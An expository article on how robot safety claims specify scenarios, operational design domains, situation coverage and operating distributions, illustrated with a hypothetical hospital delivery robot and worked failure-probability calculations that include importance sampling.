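# Scenario distributions and perturbation ranges in robot safety claims

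## What a robot safety claim has to specify

A robot safety claim is a statement that, under stated conditions, a named robot system keeps the probability of a defined harmful event below a stated level or rules the event out. A manufacturer makes one when it tells a hospital that a delivery robot is safe around patients, and a researcher makes one when she publishes a collision rate for a new controller. The conditions are the places, tasks, people, disturbances and sensor faults that the claim covers, and how often each occurs. Without them, a failure rate has no definite meaning, because the same robot can fail often in one setting and rarely in another.

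A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. On each trip it meets one of three conditions: an empty corridor, a busy corridor, or a busy corridor with a blind doorway, from which a person can step out before the robot's sensors can detect them. The harmful event is contact with a person. One tester runs the robot at night, mostly in empty corridors, and reports almost no contacts. Another runs it past the doorway at midday and reports many. Both results are correct, but they measure different quantities, and a buyer who reads only "failure rate" cannot tell which number applies to her building.

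A single robot's results can vary widely across scenarios. In *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation*, Arnold and Alexander (2013) ran one controller on a simulated four-wheeled robot in 500 automatically generated situations, each with a random map and up to five other robots that made no attempt to avoid collisions. They scored each run's risk by adding penalties for unwanted events. The mean score was 61, and the three highest were 3064, 1574 and 988. In the worst run, the robot rounded a corner, hit another robot outside its field of view, and kept driving into it because it still could not see it. Arnold and Alexander tuned the penalties by trial and error, so the fiftyfold difference between the worst score and the mean is not a ratio of failure probabilities. But all three of the worst runs involved collisions with the other robots, and tests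 without those robots would not have produced these collisions.

### The parts of a claim

A reader can check a claim only if its author has filled in six things. The entries for the hospital robot are invented.

| Part | What the author states | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Hardware, software release, settings | One model, one software release, top speed 1 m/s |
| Task | What the robot does, and when a run starts and ends | One delivery, from the pharmacy door to the ward desk |
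| Harmful event | The outcome that counts as a failure | Any contact with a person |
| Conditions | What may vary, within which limits, and how often | The three corridor conditions, each with its frequency |
| Limit | A probability, or a worst case that must never occur | Contact in at most one delivery in 1,000 |
| Confidence | How strongly the test results support the limit | 95% |

The task matters because it defines the unit of counting, an episode, which is one complete run of the task from its starting conditions to its end. Arnold and Alexander stopped each run after 120 seconds of computing time, which was about ten minutes of simulated time but varied from run to run. That limit is fine for finding faults but would be a poor basis for a failure rate, since a faster computer would simulate more driving in each run and give the robot more chances to collide.

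A safety claim has to define the harmful event just as carefully. In the worst of the 500 runs, the software logged a very large number of collisions, all from one robot pushing against another, which would be one failure if counted by episode. Severity is separate from the event itself. In the October 2025 draft of ISO 12100, its basic machine-safety standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A claim about "any contact" counts a brushed sleeve and a broken hip the same way. To separate them, an author has to set a force limit or make a separate claim for each.

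The limit can take two forms. A worst-case limit excludes the harmful event everywhere within the stated conditions, so a single counterexample refutes it. A probabilistic limit caps the failure probability, which is the chance that the event occurs in one episode drawn from a stated distribution of conditions. The distribution specifies how often each condition occurs, so the failure probability depends on those frequencies as well as on the robot.

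Testers must infer that probability from failure counts, which depend partly on luck. A robot that fails in 1% of deliveries will still complete 50 deliveries without a failure about 60% of the time. Testers can allow for this by computing an upper confidence bound from their results. If they repeated the test campaign many times, a 95% bound would fall below the true failure probability in at most 5% of campaigns. The ISO draft includes a similar warning that the absence of an accident history should not count as a presumption of low risk.

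### Scenes, scenarios and episodes

Most of the vocabulary for stating conditions comes from automated driving, where testers had a practical reason to develop it. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) argue that proving safety by the number of kilometres driven costs too much once the vehicle does most of the driving. They propose deliberately varying the situations instead.

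For road vehicles, ISO (2022) defines a scene as a snapshot of everything of interest at one moment, including the vehicle, the static surroundings, the other actors and the relations between them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes. In ISO's example, a pedestrian steps into the street while a car approaches at a preset speed, and the car should brake and wait until the pedestrian has crossed. For a hospital robot, one scene might have the robot two metres short of a doorway and a nurse standing behind the door frame. The scenario starts there and continues until she has stepped out and they have passed each other. According to ASAM's *Key terminology*, part of an industry standard for writing driving scenarios, a complete description specifies where the scenario takes place, who takes part, what they do and when.

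A scenario describes how the robot's surroundings develop, while an episode also includes what the robot did in them. Arnold and Alexander reject tests that consist of a fixed list of stimuli because a robot's actions change its surroundings, and those changes affect its later behaviour. For example, a nurse who sees the robot stop will probably walk on, but she may step back if it keeps coming. A useful scenario therefore has to include a rule for how she reacts as well as a path for her to walk.

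### One scenario at four levels of detail

Menzel and colleagues proposed describing scenarios at functional, logical and concrete levels. Other researchers later added an abstract level between functional and logical. FAME's *Concrete scenario* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility that refers to the ISO vocabulary, lists all four in the order below. It notes that the number of scenarios tends to grow from top to bottom. The examples below describe the blind doorway at each level, again with invented values.

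| Level | Form | The blind doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language | The robot drives along a busy corridor. A person steps out of a doorway that its sensors cannot see into. |
| Abstract | Formal constraints on what happens and in what order | The person is out of the robot's view until they cross the door line. At that moment the robot is still approaching the doorway. Later the person is in the robot's path. |
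| Logical | Named parameters with ranges | Corridor width 2.0–3.0 m; robot speed 0.5–1.0 m/s; walking speed 0.8–1.6 m/s; robot's distance from the doorway when the person appears 0.5–3.0 m |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 2.4 m; 0.8 m/s; 1.2 m/s; 1.5 m |

*SceML* (2021), a modelling framework for vehicle tests, illustrates the step from ranges to values. In its example, a bicycle crosses in front of a turning car. The logical level gives the bicycle's speed as a range, 0.8 to 1.2 m/s, and the concrete level fixes it at 1.0 m/s.

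A concrete scenario, or configuration, does not always determine everything that happens in a run. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) points out that the original definition left open whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the whole course of events, and it distinguishes two senses of the term. The first is a complete record, a function that assigns a scene to every point in time, such as a log from a finished run. The second is a specification written before the run, which determines a unique course of events only if the tester also chooses deterministic models for everyone involved. A configuration in a test plan is of the second kind. If the robot's software or the simulated nurse makes random choices, the same configuration can lead to contact in one episode and no contact in the next.

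The choice between an abstract and a logical scenario also affects what a claim covers. Neurohr and colleagues observe that the author of a logical scenario must name every degree of freedom as a parameter, whereas in an abstract scenario any variable of the underlying model may vary unless a constraint fixes it. Floor friction is not among the four parameters in the table, so every test drawn from that logical description could take place on the same dry floor, and the results would apply only to that floor. The abstract description includes wet floors if the corridor model contains friction, and the tests must then include them too. Parameter ranges are still popular because they are easy to use. Neurohr and colleagues report that drawing thousands of configurations from them usually takes seconds, while finding runs that satisfy a set of logical constraints can be hard and, for some logics,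 undecidable.

Parameter ranges alone cannot support a failure probability. Neurohr and colleagues treat a logical scenario as a function from a parameter space X to courses of events. In their smallest example, a vehicle starts at position 0 and moves at a constant speed x, where X is the interval from 1 to 3. Its position at time t is x·t, so choosing x = 2 gives the single course 2t. With only the interval, a tester can ask whether any speed in it leads to a collision. To ask how often collisions happen, she needs a probability distribution over the speeds, which determines a distribution over the courses of events. Menzel and colleagues made the distribution over parameters an optional part of a logical scenario. Although a worst-case claim can omit it, a claim such as "one delivery in 1,000" must specify it.

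They also allowed for dependence between parameters, for instance between lane width and the radius of a curve. According to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners have not adopted such relations, and the standard format for driving scenarios does not include them. This omission matters in crowded corridors, where people walk more slowly as crowding rises. A test generator that draws speed and crowding independently will simulate some nurses moving unrealistically fast through a crowd. The scenario model is the complete statement of what may vary between episodes, within which limits, in which combinations and how often.

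No scenario model of an open environment is exhaustive. Hawkins makes this point about public roads in *Defining operating scenarios* and concludes that the set of scenarios needs its own evidence, such as a comparison with data from vehicles in operation. The hospital could compare its three conditions with a week of corridor recordings. If wheeled patient beds appear in the recordings every hour, the conditions omit a common situation.

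### Three older versions of the idea

Engineers in three fields arrived at the need for stated conditions separately, and each field supplied a different piece.

Machine safety focuses more on the boundary of the conditions a claim covers than on how often those conditions occur. The edition of ISO 12100 now in force (ISO, 2010) has a clause on the limits of the machinery, divided into use, space and time. In the 2025 draft, risk assessment begins with these limits. They cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the people a designer has to consider include visitors and children with very little awareness of the machine. Other limits cover temperature, dust, wet weather and direct sunlight. Designers also consider how often people enter the danger zone, but according to the draft, only a qualitative estimate of risk is possible in many applications. The revision is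 unfinished. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, lists a July 2026 draft with a public enquiry until 14 September.

The practice of assigning frequencies to scenarios comes from software reliability engineering. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described the operational profile, a quantitative characterization of how people will use a system. Lecture slides by Musa (1999) give an example for a telephone service, with probabilities that add up to 1: an answered voice call to a customer without a pager has probability 0.18, the same call without an answer 0.17, a fax call 0.15, and so on. Briand (2010), in slides for a university course, explains that reliability presupposes a specified environment, so test results support claims about the field only if the test conditions are similar to those in the field. A robot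 needs a longer list than a telephone exchange, because the list has to separate situations that the software treats as the same operation, such as a delivery past a blind doorway and a delivery along an empty corridor.

For automated driving, SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a given system is specifically designed to function. SAE International first issued this taxonomy of driving automation in 2014 and last revised it in 2021. An ODD can include restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, as BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) notes. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle must also detect after release when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk.

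### What varies from one episode to the next

Within any such boundary, four sources of variation can make two deliveries by the hospital robot turn out differently. The first is the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in the robot's planner or in a simulator. The second is the physical environment, including friction, lighting, the weight of the load and the position of a parked trolley. The third is people, who differ in how fast they walk, whether they look up from a phone, and what they do when a robot approaches. The fourth is the sensors, which can fail or degrade, so that a laser scanner misses a dark trouser leg or a camera delivers its image late. A tester who varies only the seed has measured the robot on one floor and at one doorway, with one nurse who always steps out at the same moment and sensors that always work.

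## The set of conditions a claim covers

A safety claim covers some combinations of conditions and excludes the rest, and only harmful events under the covered conditions count against it. A phrase such as "for indoor use in hospitals" leaves the covered conditions vague, so a maker and a buyer could both read it in good faith and still disagree about whether it covers a ramp, a wet floor or a power cut.

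### Attributes, statements and the set they define

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives exact definitions for road vehicles that also work for other robots. They start from attributes. An attribute is a named feature of the conditions, and its data type is the set of values it can take. For example, road type might be motorway, regional or rural, the presence of a pedestrian is true or false, and speed is a real number. If the attributes have data types D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ, the operational domain (OD) is

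OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ,

which is the set of all combinations that contain one value for each attribute. The ODD is the subset of those combinations in which the makers of one particular system designed it to work safely. A change of sensors can therefore change the ODD while the operational domain stays the same.

The ODD specification defines this subset with written statements, each comparing an attribute with a value using =, <, >, ≤ or ≥. The writer can negate a statement with "not" and join several with "and". The specification is always a finite list, even if the ODD contains infinitely many combinations.

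Shakeri's example is a car that may drive only on motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. The formal version of the speed limit is "speed < 60", which puts a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h outside the ODD, although the English description allows it. Whoever writes the formula has to decide whether the ODD includes that speed.

A specification for the hospital robot could look like this, with invented values. It includes the robot's speed and load, although they are not part of its surroundings, just as Shakeri's example includes the car's speed.

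| Attribute | Data type | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | dry, wet, carpet | not (floor = carpet) |
| Load | number, in kg | load ≤ 40 |
| Corridor width | number, in m | width ≥ 2.0 |
| Robot speed | number, in m/s | speed ≤ 1.0 |
| Lights | on, off | lights = on |
| Wheeled bed in the corridor | true, false | bed = false |

A delivery of 12 kg at 0.8 m/s along a dry, lit corridor 2.4 m wide with no bed in it satisfies all six statements. If a porter pushes a bed into the corridor, the conditions are outside the ODD.

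### Dangerous combinations of permitted values

Each statement in the table limits one attribute, regardless of the others. Because the table allows a wet floor and a full load separately, it also allows them together.

Suppose that the robot weighs 40 kg and tows its load on a trolley with unbraked wheels. A heavier trolley gives the brakes more mass to stop, while a wet floor reduces the force they can apply. If the robot uses all the available grip, and if we ignore its reaction time, its stopping distance is

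d = v²(M + m) / (2μMg),

where v is its speed, M its own mass, m the load, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. Take a speed of 1 m/s, with μ = 0.6 on a dry floor and 0.15 on a wet one. With an empty trolley of negligible weight, the robot stops in 0.08 m on the dry floor and 0.34 m on the wet one. With 40 kg, it needs 0.17 m on the dry floor and 0.68 m on the wet one. In the blind-doorway scenario, a person can appear when the robot is only 0.5 m away. The robot can stop in time on a wet floor or with a full load, but not with both.

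A conditional statement can exclude this case by requiring the load to be at most 10 kg if the floor is wet. With this limit, the robot stops within 0.42 m. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but this one can be written with just "not" and "and", as "not (floor = wet and load > 10)".

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) lists support for such conditions among its criteria for a machine-readable ODD. In its road example, lanes must be wider than 2.6 m if the ODD includes trucks. The hospital robot's maker could also write a condition on speed. At 0.8 m/s, the robot stops in 0.43 m on a wet floor even with a full load, so it could keep making heavy deliveries if it slowed to that speed on wet floors.

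### Cases the specification does not settle

*Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) describes a courier robot that meets two people carrying a large pane of glass. The robot detects the people, mistakes the glass for a gap between them and drives into it. The hospital specification has no attribute for transparent objects. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an ODD specification allows all values of any attribute it leaves out, so this collision would count against the claim. Skoglund and colleagues use a restrictive definition, under which the ODD contains only what its author explicitly included, so the maker could argue that the claim did not cover the glass.

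The permissive reading is fairer to a buyer, who cannot avoid conditions that nobody wrote down. But it does not help testers find the problem, because a test plan based on the list will not include glass.

**A value the robot cannot sense.** The hospital robot may have no sensor that distinguishes a wet floor from a dry one. Its ODD is still well defined, because it depends on the actual state of the floor, but the robot cannot apply a wet-floor rule by itself. Shakeri gives the example of a vehicle without a smoke detector. If a vehicle works equally well in smoke, its designers can deliberately ignore smoke. The hospital robot's maker could limit every load to 10 kg, which would make a wet-floor rule unnecessary. Or cleaners could close a corridor to the robot after mopping, but then the safety claim would depend on the cleaners and should mention them.

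In Shakeri's definition, an attribute has a value at a particular time and place, so a delivery can start inside the ODD and end outside it. Suppose the lights fail halfway along the corridor and the robot hits someone ten seconds later. One tester might drop this delivery from the results because the robot had left the ODD, while another might count it as a failure. A claim about failures per delivery needs a rule for such cases, whether or not the robot notices the change. The stricter rule is to count every delivery that starts inside the ODD. Otherwise, testers would discard deliveries in which the robot left the ODD through its own actions, such as exceeding its speed limit.

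### What the standards ask makers to state

ISO 34503, published in August 2023, gives developers of automated road vehicles a common list of attributes. Skoglund and colleagues built their templates from its three main groups, which are scenery (such as drivable areas and junctions), environmental conditions (such as wind and rain), and dynamic elements. Shakeri objects that the standard calls this a taxonomy of the operational design domain (ODD), although it classifies the attributes of the operational domain, which are the same for every vehicle. Each developer still has to choose the limits for a particular vehicle. According to Skoglund and colleagues, the standard relies on natural language and provides no common way to exchange specifications between tools.

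Much of that list is irrelevant inside a building. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) adopts the tagging scheme of a related standard, ISO 34504, but with attributes suited to a warehouse vehicle, such as whether it is passing through a door.

The safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which builds on ISO 12100. Its 2025 edition covers the robot itself in one part and complete robot applications in another.

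The foreseeable misuse that ISO 12100 includes in its limits can lie outside the ODD. If a nurse puts 60 kg on the hospital robot's trolley, the delivery exceeds the load limit, so a collision during it does not refute a claim restricted to the ODD. But the maker can easily foresee an overloaded trolley, so the risk assessment has to address it. The maker might, for example, add a scale that stops the robot from setting off when overloaded.

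### Situation coverage

Once the set is defined, testers need to know how much of it they have tested. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposed a measure of this for autonomous robots. Testers divide each attribute into a few bins, and every combination of bins forms a cell. Situation coverage is the fraction of cells with at least one test. In an example that Proma and Alexander quote from that report, a car must meet each of four kinds of road user at each of 15 junction shapes, which gives 60 cells.

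Hawkins and Alexander (2019) explain in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* why measuring how much of the program has run is not enough. If nobody wrote code for overtaking an unusually wide vehicle, testers can execute every line without discovering the omission. A grid of situations with a cell for wide vehicles would prompt them to try one.

The hospital robot's specification fixes the lights and excludes beds. If testers divide floor, load, corridor width and speed into two bins each, they get 16 cells. The number of cells grows quickly as attributes and bins are added. In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) used eight environmental attributes with six bins each and 12 ways for two cars to meet at a junction, which gives 6⁸ × 12, or about 20 million, cells. Their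 test generator therefore balanced the bins of each attribute separately. A test set balanced this way can include many wet floors and many full loads without ever combining them.

### Experiments with seeded faults

Researchers at the University of York tested whether coverage helps find faults. They seeded a robot's software with known faults and compared coverage-guided tests with randomly generated ones.

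Hawkins and Alexander simulated a car that had to find a target on a small road network. They divided three attributes, all distances, into six levels each, which gave 216 cells. The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell. The random method had the same computing time and ran every map it generated. Averaged over five repetitions, the guided tests covered about 80% of the cells and the random tests 36%, but both methods found all seven seeded faults. The average guided map revealed 5.05 faults and the average random map 4.50. In further experiments with coverage between 38% and 68%, differences in coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often a run revealed a fault.

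These faults were easy to find. About a third of runs contained an accident even without a seeded fault, so Hawkins and Alexander chose faults that would stand out from this background. The guided method had a clearer advantage for two faults that affected the car only while it was overtaking, finding each in 16 percentage points more runs than the random method did.

Tahir and Alexander used a more realistic driving simulator, in which a car with one camera met another car at a T-junction. Without seeded faults, the car crashed in 30 of 100 runs with either random or coverage-guided testing. They then seeded three faults, one at a time, and subtracted 30 from each crash count. By this count, random testing triggered the faults 39, 24 and 10 times, and coverage-guided testing triggered them 28, 21 and 7 times. The largest difference was between 69 and 58 crashes before the subtraction. If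 the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

Proma and Alexander suspected that these faults had been too severe to reveal a benefit from coverage, so they repeated the experiment with milder versions and again found none. In one coverage-guided test, the car had fewer failures with a fault than without it, which shows how noisy this kind of comparison is.

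Spacing scenarios more evenly also gave Tahir and Alexander steadier failure rates for each of the 12 junction situations. Random generation tested some situations so rarely that a few crashes produced a failure rate of 100%.

In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) simulated a cobot, a robot that shares its workspace with people, whose arm moved between a bench and a welder without a safety cage. They varied the positions of the arm and the operator and switched a speed restriction on or off. They gave random testing and five guided search methods 1,000 runs each. All six methods triggered every listed hazard and unsafe action, and each covered between 54.1% and 55.0% of the possible states of pairs of conditions. Hazards were so common in this setup that it was hardly possible to tell a good method from a poor one.

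Full coverage was also impossible because some pairs of conditions cannot occur together, such as the operator standing at the bench and at the welder. The tests did find a real problem in the setup: the arm could reach outside its cell and hit the operator. Proma and Alexander object that the guided searches looked for safety problems rather than untested situations, so the results would be weak evidence of thorough testing.

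In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) tested a drone in a simulated mine. They chose five attributes with two values each, which gave 32 cells. They injected three faults: a three-second delay in detecting people, a false collision signal every 20 seconds, and too large a tolerance for reaching a waypoint. All three led to a safety violation. They did not compare their method with random testing.

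Proma (2026), in *Targeting the Right Situations*, later used the same simulation framework to compare random tests with guided tests, which targeted the most dangerous conditions. Expert rules assigned each situation a risk score, with higher scores for dark, narrow tunnels, and the guided tests used only situations that scored above 0.7. Across five faulty versions of the flight software, with ten runs each, the guided tests detected the fault in 48 of 50 runs and the random tests detected it in 12.

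That difference is much larger than in the earlier studies, but it concerns risk targeting, which deliberately ignores most of the set. Proma also doesn't report any runs of the fault-free drone under the high-risk conditions. In the SCALOFT trials, the drone hit a bar in total darkness before the researchers had injected any faults. Some of the 48 detections may therefore be due to difficult flying conditions rather than faulty software.

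### Why full coverage gives no failure probability

Passing one test in every cell of the hospital robot's grid cannot rule out contact with a person, even for a worst-case claim. As Hawkins and Alexander note, dividing conditions into cells assumes that all situations in a cell lead to the same faulty behaviour. That assumption can easily fail if the grid uses the six original limits, without the conditional statement, and puts all loads up to 20 kg in one bin. On a wet floor at full speed, the robot stops in 0.38 m with a 5 kg load and passes the test. With 20 kg, in the same cell, it needs 0.51 m and hits a person who appears 0.5 m away.

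Calculating a failure probability also requires knowing how often the robot fails in each cell and how often each cell occurs in use. Suppose coverage is 100%, and the robot hits someone in one of every ten heavy deliveries on a wet floor and never otherwise. It fails once in 100 deliveries at a hospital where 10% of deliveries are of this kind, and once in 1,000 at a hospital where only 1% are.

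Proma and colleagues had to add such probabilities in their warehouse study. They defined 16 cells using four yes-or-no attributes: whether the vehicle was passing through a door, and whether there was an obstacle, a person or another vehicle. For each cell, they specified the probabilities of staying there, moving to another cell or failing. In the emptiest cell, for example, the vehicle had a 0.85 probability of staying there at the next step, 0.03 of encountering a person and 0.01 of failing. A program then calculated that the probability of failing in fewer than ten steps was 0.20 from the emptiest cell and 0.44 from the worst one, in which another vehicle was nearby. These figures come from a preliminary example and refer to steps in a model rather than complete missions.

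The calculation included only 12 of the 16 cells. Proma and colleagues removed the four cells that combined a door with an obstacle because they assumed, for their example, that testing had never produced them. This gave those situations a probability of zero, although a warehouse vehicle could well encounter a box behind a door.

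## How often each condition occurs

The operating distribution is missing. It gives the probability of each condition in actual use, and Musa called it the operational profile. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) observe that an operational design domain (ODD) is an operational profile without the probabilities. They write about automated vehicles, but the point holds for any robot.

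### The same robot at two hospitals

Suppose that every delivery meets exactly one of m conditions. Let pᵢ be the probability that a delivery meets condition i, and θᵢ the probability of contact in a delivery that does. The failure probability is then

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₘθₘ.

The pᵢ are weights that add up to 1, and the θᵢ are conditional failure probabilities. Zhao and colleagues use the same sum for road traffic and call the result the probability of failure per scenario.

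With invented numbers for the hospital robot's three conditions, the sum looks like this:

| Condition | Conditional failure probability | Weight at site A | Weight at site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Busy corridor | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Busy corridor with a blind doorway | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| **All deliveries** | | **0.00047** | **0.00285** |

The contact rate at site A is 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00047 per delivery. Contact is six times as frequent at site B, although the robot and the ODD are the same. A claim of at most one contact in 1,000 deliveries therefore holds only at site A.

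A tester who runs equal numbers of deliveries in the three conditions will find a rate of about 0.0074. That is almost 16 times the rate at site A and more than twice the rate at site B, so it is a poor estimate for either hospital.

The weights also determine which repairs are worth making. Musa recommended allocating development effort to functions according to their use. Following this literally at site A would put 90% of the effort into empty corridors, where only 19% of the contacts happen. The doorway accounts for 43% of the contacts, although the robot passes it in only 1% of deliveries. An update that halves the conditional failure probability at the doorway lowers the rate by 0.0001 at site A and by 0.001 at site B.

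*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about software, using an old IBM study by Adams. About a third of the faults Adams examined each caused a failure once every 5,000 years of use on average, though Zhao and colleagues put the share at over 60%. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. So a long list of repaired faults is weak evidence that a robot has become safer.

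### Where the weights come from

For a robot already in service, the best source is a log that assigns each delivery to a condition. The log has to count deliveries because the formula weights each condition by its share of deliveries. A corridor that is busy for three hours a day is busy 12.5% of the time, but if half of all deliveries fall into those hours, the weight of "busy" is at least 0.5. A camera survey of the corridor measures only the share of time, so the surveyor also needs the delivery schedule to calculate the share of deliveries.

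Logs can also miss conditions that occurred. If a nurse waits behind the door frame until the robot passes, the robot may record an empty doorway, and its log then understates how often people were there.

Before the robot arrives, the maker has to rely on surveys, logs from similar hospitals and estimates by people who know the building. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) describes the equivalent for new software, where market research and products with similar functions give a rough profile.

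An estimator can also calculate the weights from how likely each condition is to follow another. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes usage models, which list the states a system can be in during use and the probability of each move from one state to another. Suppose a busy stretch of corridor follows an empty one with probability 0.1, and an empty stretch follows a busy one with probability 0.3. In the long run, 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25% of stretches are busy. The model can also generate whole deliveries, with crowded stretches bunched together as they would be in a real building.

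Published examples often skip this work and simply state the weights. This is harmless when demonstrating a method, but in a safety claim it would leave the most influential numbers without evidence.

### Conditions that occur together

Estimating the failure probability requires knowing how often attributes occur together, not only how often each occurs. Suppose the floor is wet in 10% of deliveries and the trolley is heavy in 20%. If the two are independent, 2% of deliveries combine them. But if the cleaners mop at night and heavy loads travel only by day, the combination never occurs, and if heavy loads go out just after mopping, it could occur in as many as 10% of deliveries. If the robot hits someone in one of every ten deliveries with this combination and never otherwise, the failure probability is 0.002 under independence, but could be anywhere from 0 to 0.01 given only the two separate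 frequencies.

The estimator therefore needs a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of values. The easiest way to get one is to log all the attributes of each delivery together. A table of monthly averages, with one line for floors and another for loads, doesn't show how often particular floors and loads occurred together.

The mix of people within a single condition can also differ between sites. The figure of 0.02 for the blind doorway is an average over everyone who steps out of it. Suppose half of them stroll, with a contact probability of 0.005, and half hurry, with a contact probability of 0.035. At an emergency department where 80% hurry, the average rises to 0.029. If site B is such a place, its overall rate is 0.00375 rather than 0.00285, even though all three weights in the table were right. A buyer who combines her own weights with the maker's conditional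 failure probabilities assumes that the mix within each condition is the same at both sites.

### How errors in the weights carry through

Moving a share δ of deliveries from condition j to condition i changes the failure probability by δ(θᵢ − θⱼ). At site A, moving one percentage point of deliveries from empty corridors to the blind doorway adds 0.0002 to the failure probability, a 42% increase. Moving it to busy corridors instead raises the probability by 4%. A surveyor with limited time should therefore use it to count doorway passes. If those passes replace deliveries along empty corridors, the claim of one contact in 1,000 holds at site A until they reach about 3.7% of deliveries.

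A log gives a range for each weight rather than a single value. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a simple formula for it. If m of M logged cases belong to a condition, its expected weight lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where the assessor chooses s. It works like s additional cases about which she knows nothing. Take s = 2 and a log of 200 deliveries from site A, with 180 in empty corridors, 18 in busy ones and two past the doorway. If both unknown deliveries were in empty corridors, the failure probability is 0.00047. If both passed the doorway, it is 0.00066.

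This range does not account for chance variation in which 200 deliveries were logged. If 3% of a hospital's deliveries pass the doorway, a log of 200 deliveries would still contain two or fewer such passes about 6% of the time. The failure probability at that hospital would be 0.00087.

Uncertain weights sometimes matter less than limited test evidence. Tunctürk and colleagues studied software rather than robots. In their system, three language models read hazard statements from web pages about chemicals and then vote. They declared that 20% of the substances would have only one hazard statement. When they let this share vary between 5% and 35%, the width of the range for the system's failure probability grew from 0.026 to 0.038. Most of that width came from the limited test evidence about the models, so more tests would have narrowed the range more than a better usage log.

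### Correcting for a different test distribution

Testers usually have good reasons not to copy the operating distribution. In 1,000 deliveries with site A's weights, the robot would pass the blind doorway about ten times, most likely without touching anyone. Testers can instead use importance sampling, which means choosing a test distribution with many more doorway passes and then correcting the result for the difference.

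If p(x) is the probability of condition x in operation and q(x) its probability in testing, each test result gets the correction factor

w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

The estimate from N tests is

θ̂ = (1/N) × [w(x₁)f(x₁) + … + w(x_N)f(x_N)],

where f is 1 if contact occurred and 0 if not. If testers choose a condition ten times as often as it occurs in operation, they see ten times as many of its failures, and each one counts for a tenth.

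Suppose testers simulate 10,000 deliveries in each of the three conditions and the contacts come out exactly as expected:

| Condition | Deliveries | Contacts | Factor for site A | Factor for site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 10,000 | 1 | 2.70 | 1.50 |
| Busy corridor | 10,000 | 20 | 0.27 | 1.20 |
| Blind doorway | 10,000 | 200 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

For site A, the corrected number of contacts is 2.7 × 1 + 0.27 × 20 + 0.03 × 200 = 14.1, and 14.1 / 30,000 gives 0.00047 again. For site B, it is 85.5, which gives 0.00285. The maker can use one test campaign for both hospitals, and later for a third hospital, as long as the conditional failure probabilities are the same at each.

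Large factors make the estimate sensitive to luck. The single contact in an empty corridor counts 90 times as much at site A as a contact at the doorway. If there had been three such contacts, which is not very unlikely, the estimate for site A would have been 0.00065. Testing all conditions equally is also not a very good test distribution for a site where 90% of deliveries meet an empty corridor, so the gain in precision is modest. The typical chance error for site A is 0.00010, compared with 0.00013 for 30,000 deliveries simulated with site A's own weights.

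The method fails if a condition was never tested, because q(x) is then 0, the factor is undefined, and there are no results to correct. If the testers leave out the doorway, the corrected estimate is 0.00027 for site A and 0.00085 for site B. Site B would then appear to meet the limit of one contact in 1,000, although its true rate is almost three times that.

Averaging the correction factors across all tests can reveal some untested conditions. The average should be 1, but at site B it is only 0.90 because the tests omit the doorway, which has a weight of 0.10 in the operating distribution. A cautious tester could assume that the robot always hits someone there. This gives a correct upper limit of about 0.10 on the collision probability, but that limit is too high to be useful as a safety claim. The check also works only if the operating distribution includes the doorway. If the survey missed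 it too, the factors average 1 and the check does not detect the omission.

### Finding rare failures and estimating their frequency

In the hospital example, the testers already knew where to look. Often they don't, and failures occur at an unusual combination of values within a permitted range. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how to find the region where failures happen, test it more heavily, and correct for the extra testing. DNV is a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. The method comes from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, a 2026 paper by Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues at Berkeley and DNV.

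The researchers begin with a set of starting conditions that a simplified model classifies as safe, and use a more detailed simulator to look for failures among them. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the runs so far to predict which starting conditions lead to failure and how uncertain each prediction is. Most new runs start near the predicted boundary between success and failure, where the predictions are least certain. The rest start at random points, in case failures also occur where the model doesn't predict them. Finally, they draw a simple shape around the predicted failures and sample evenly from it.

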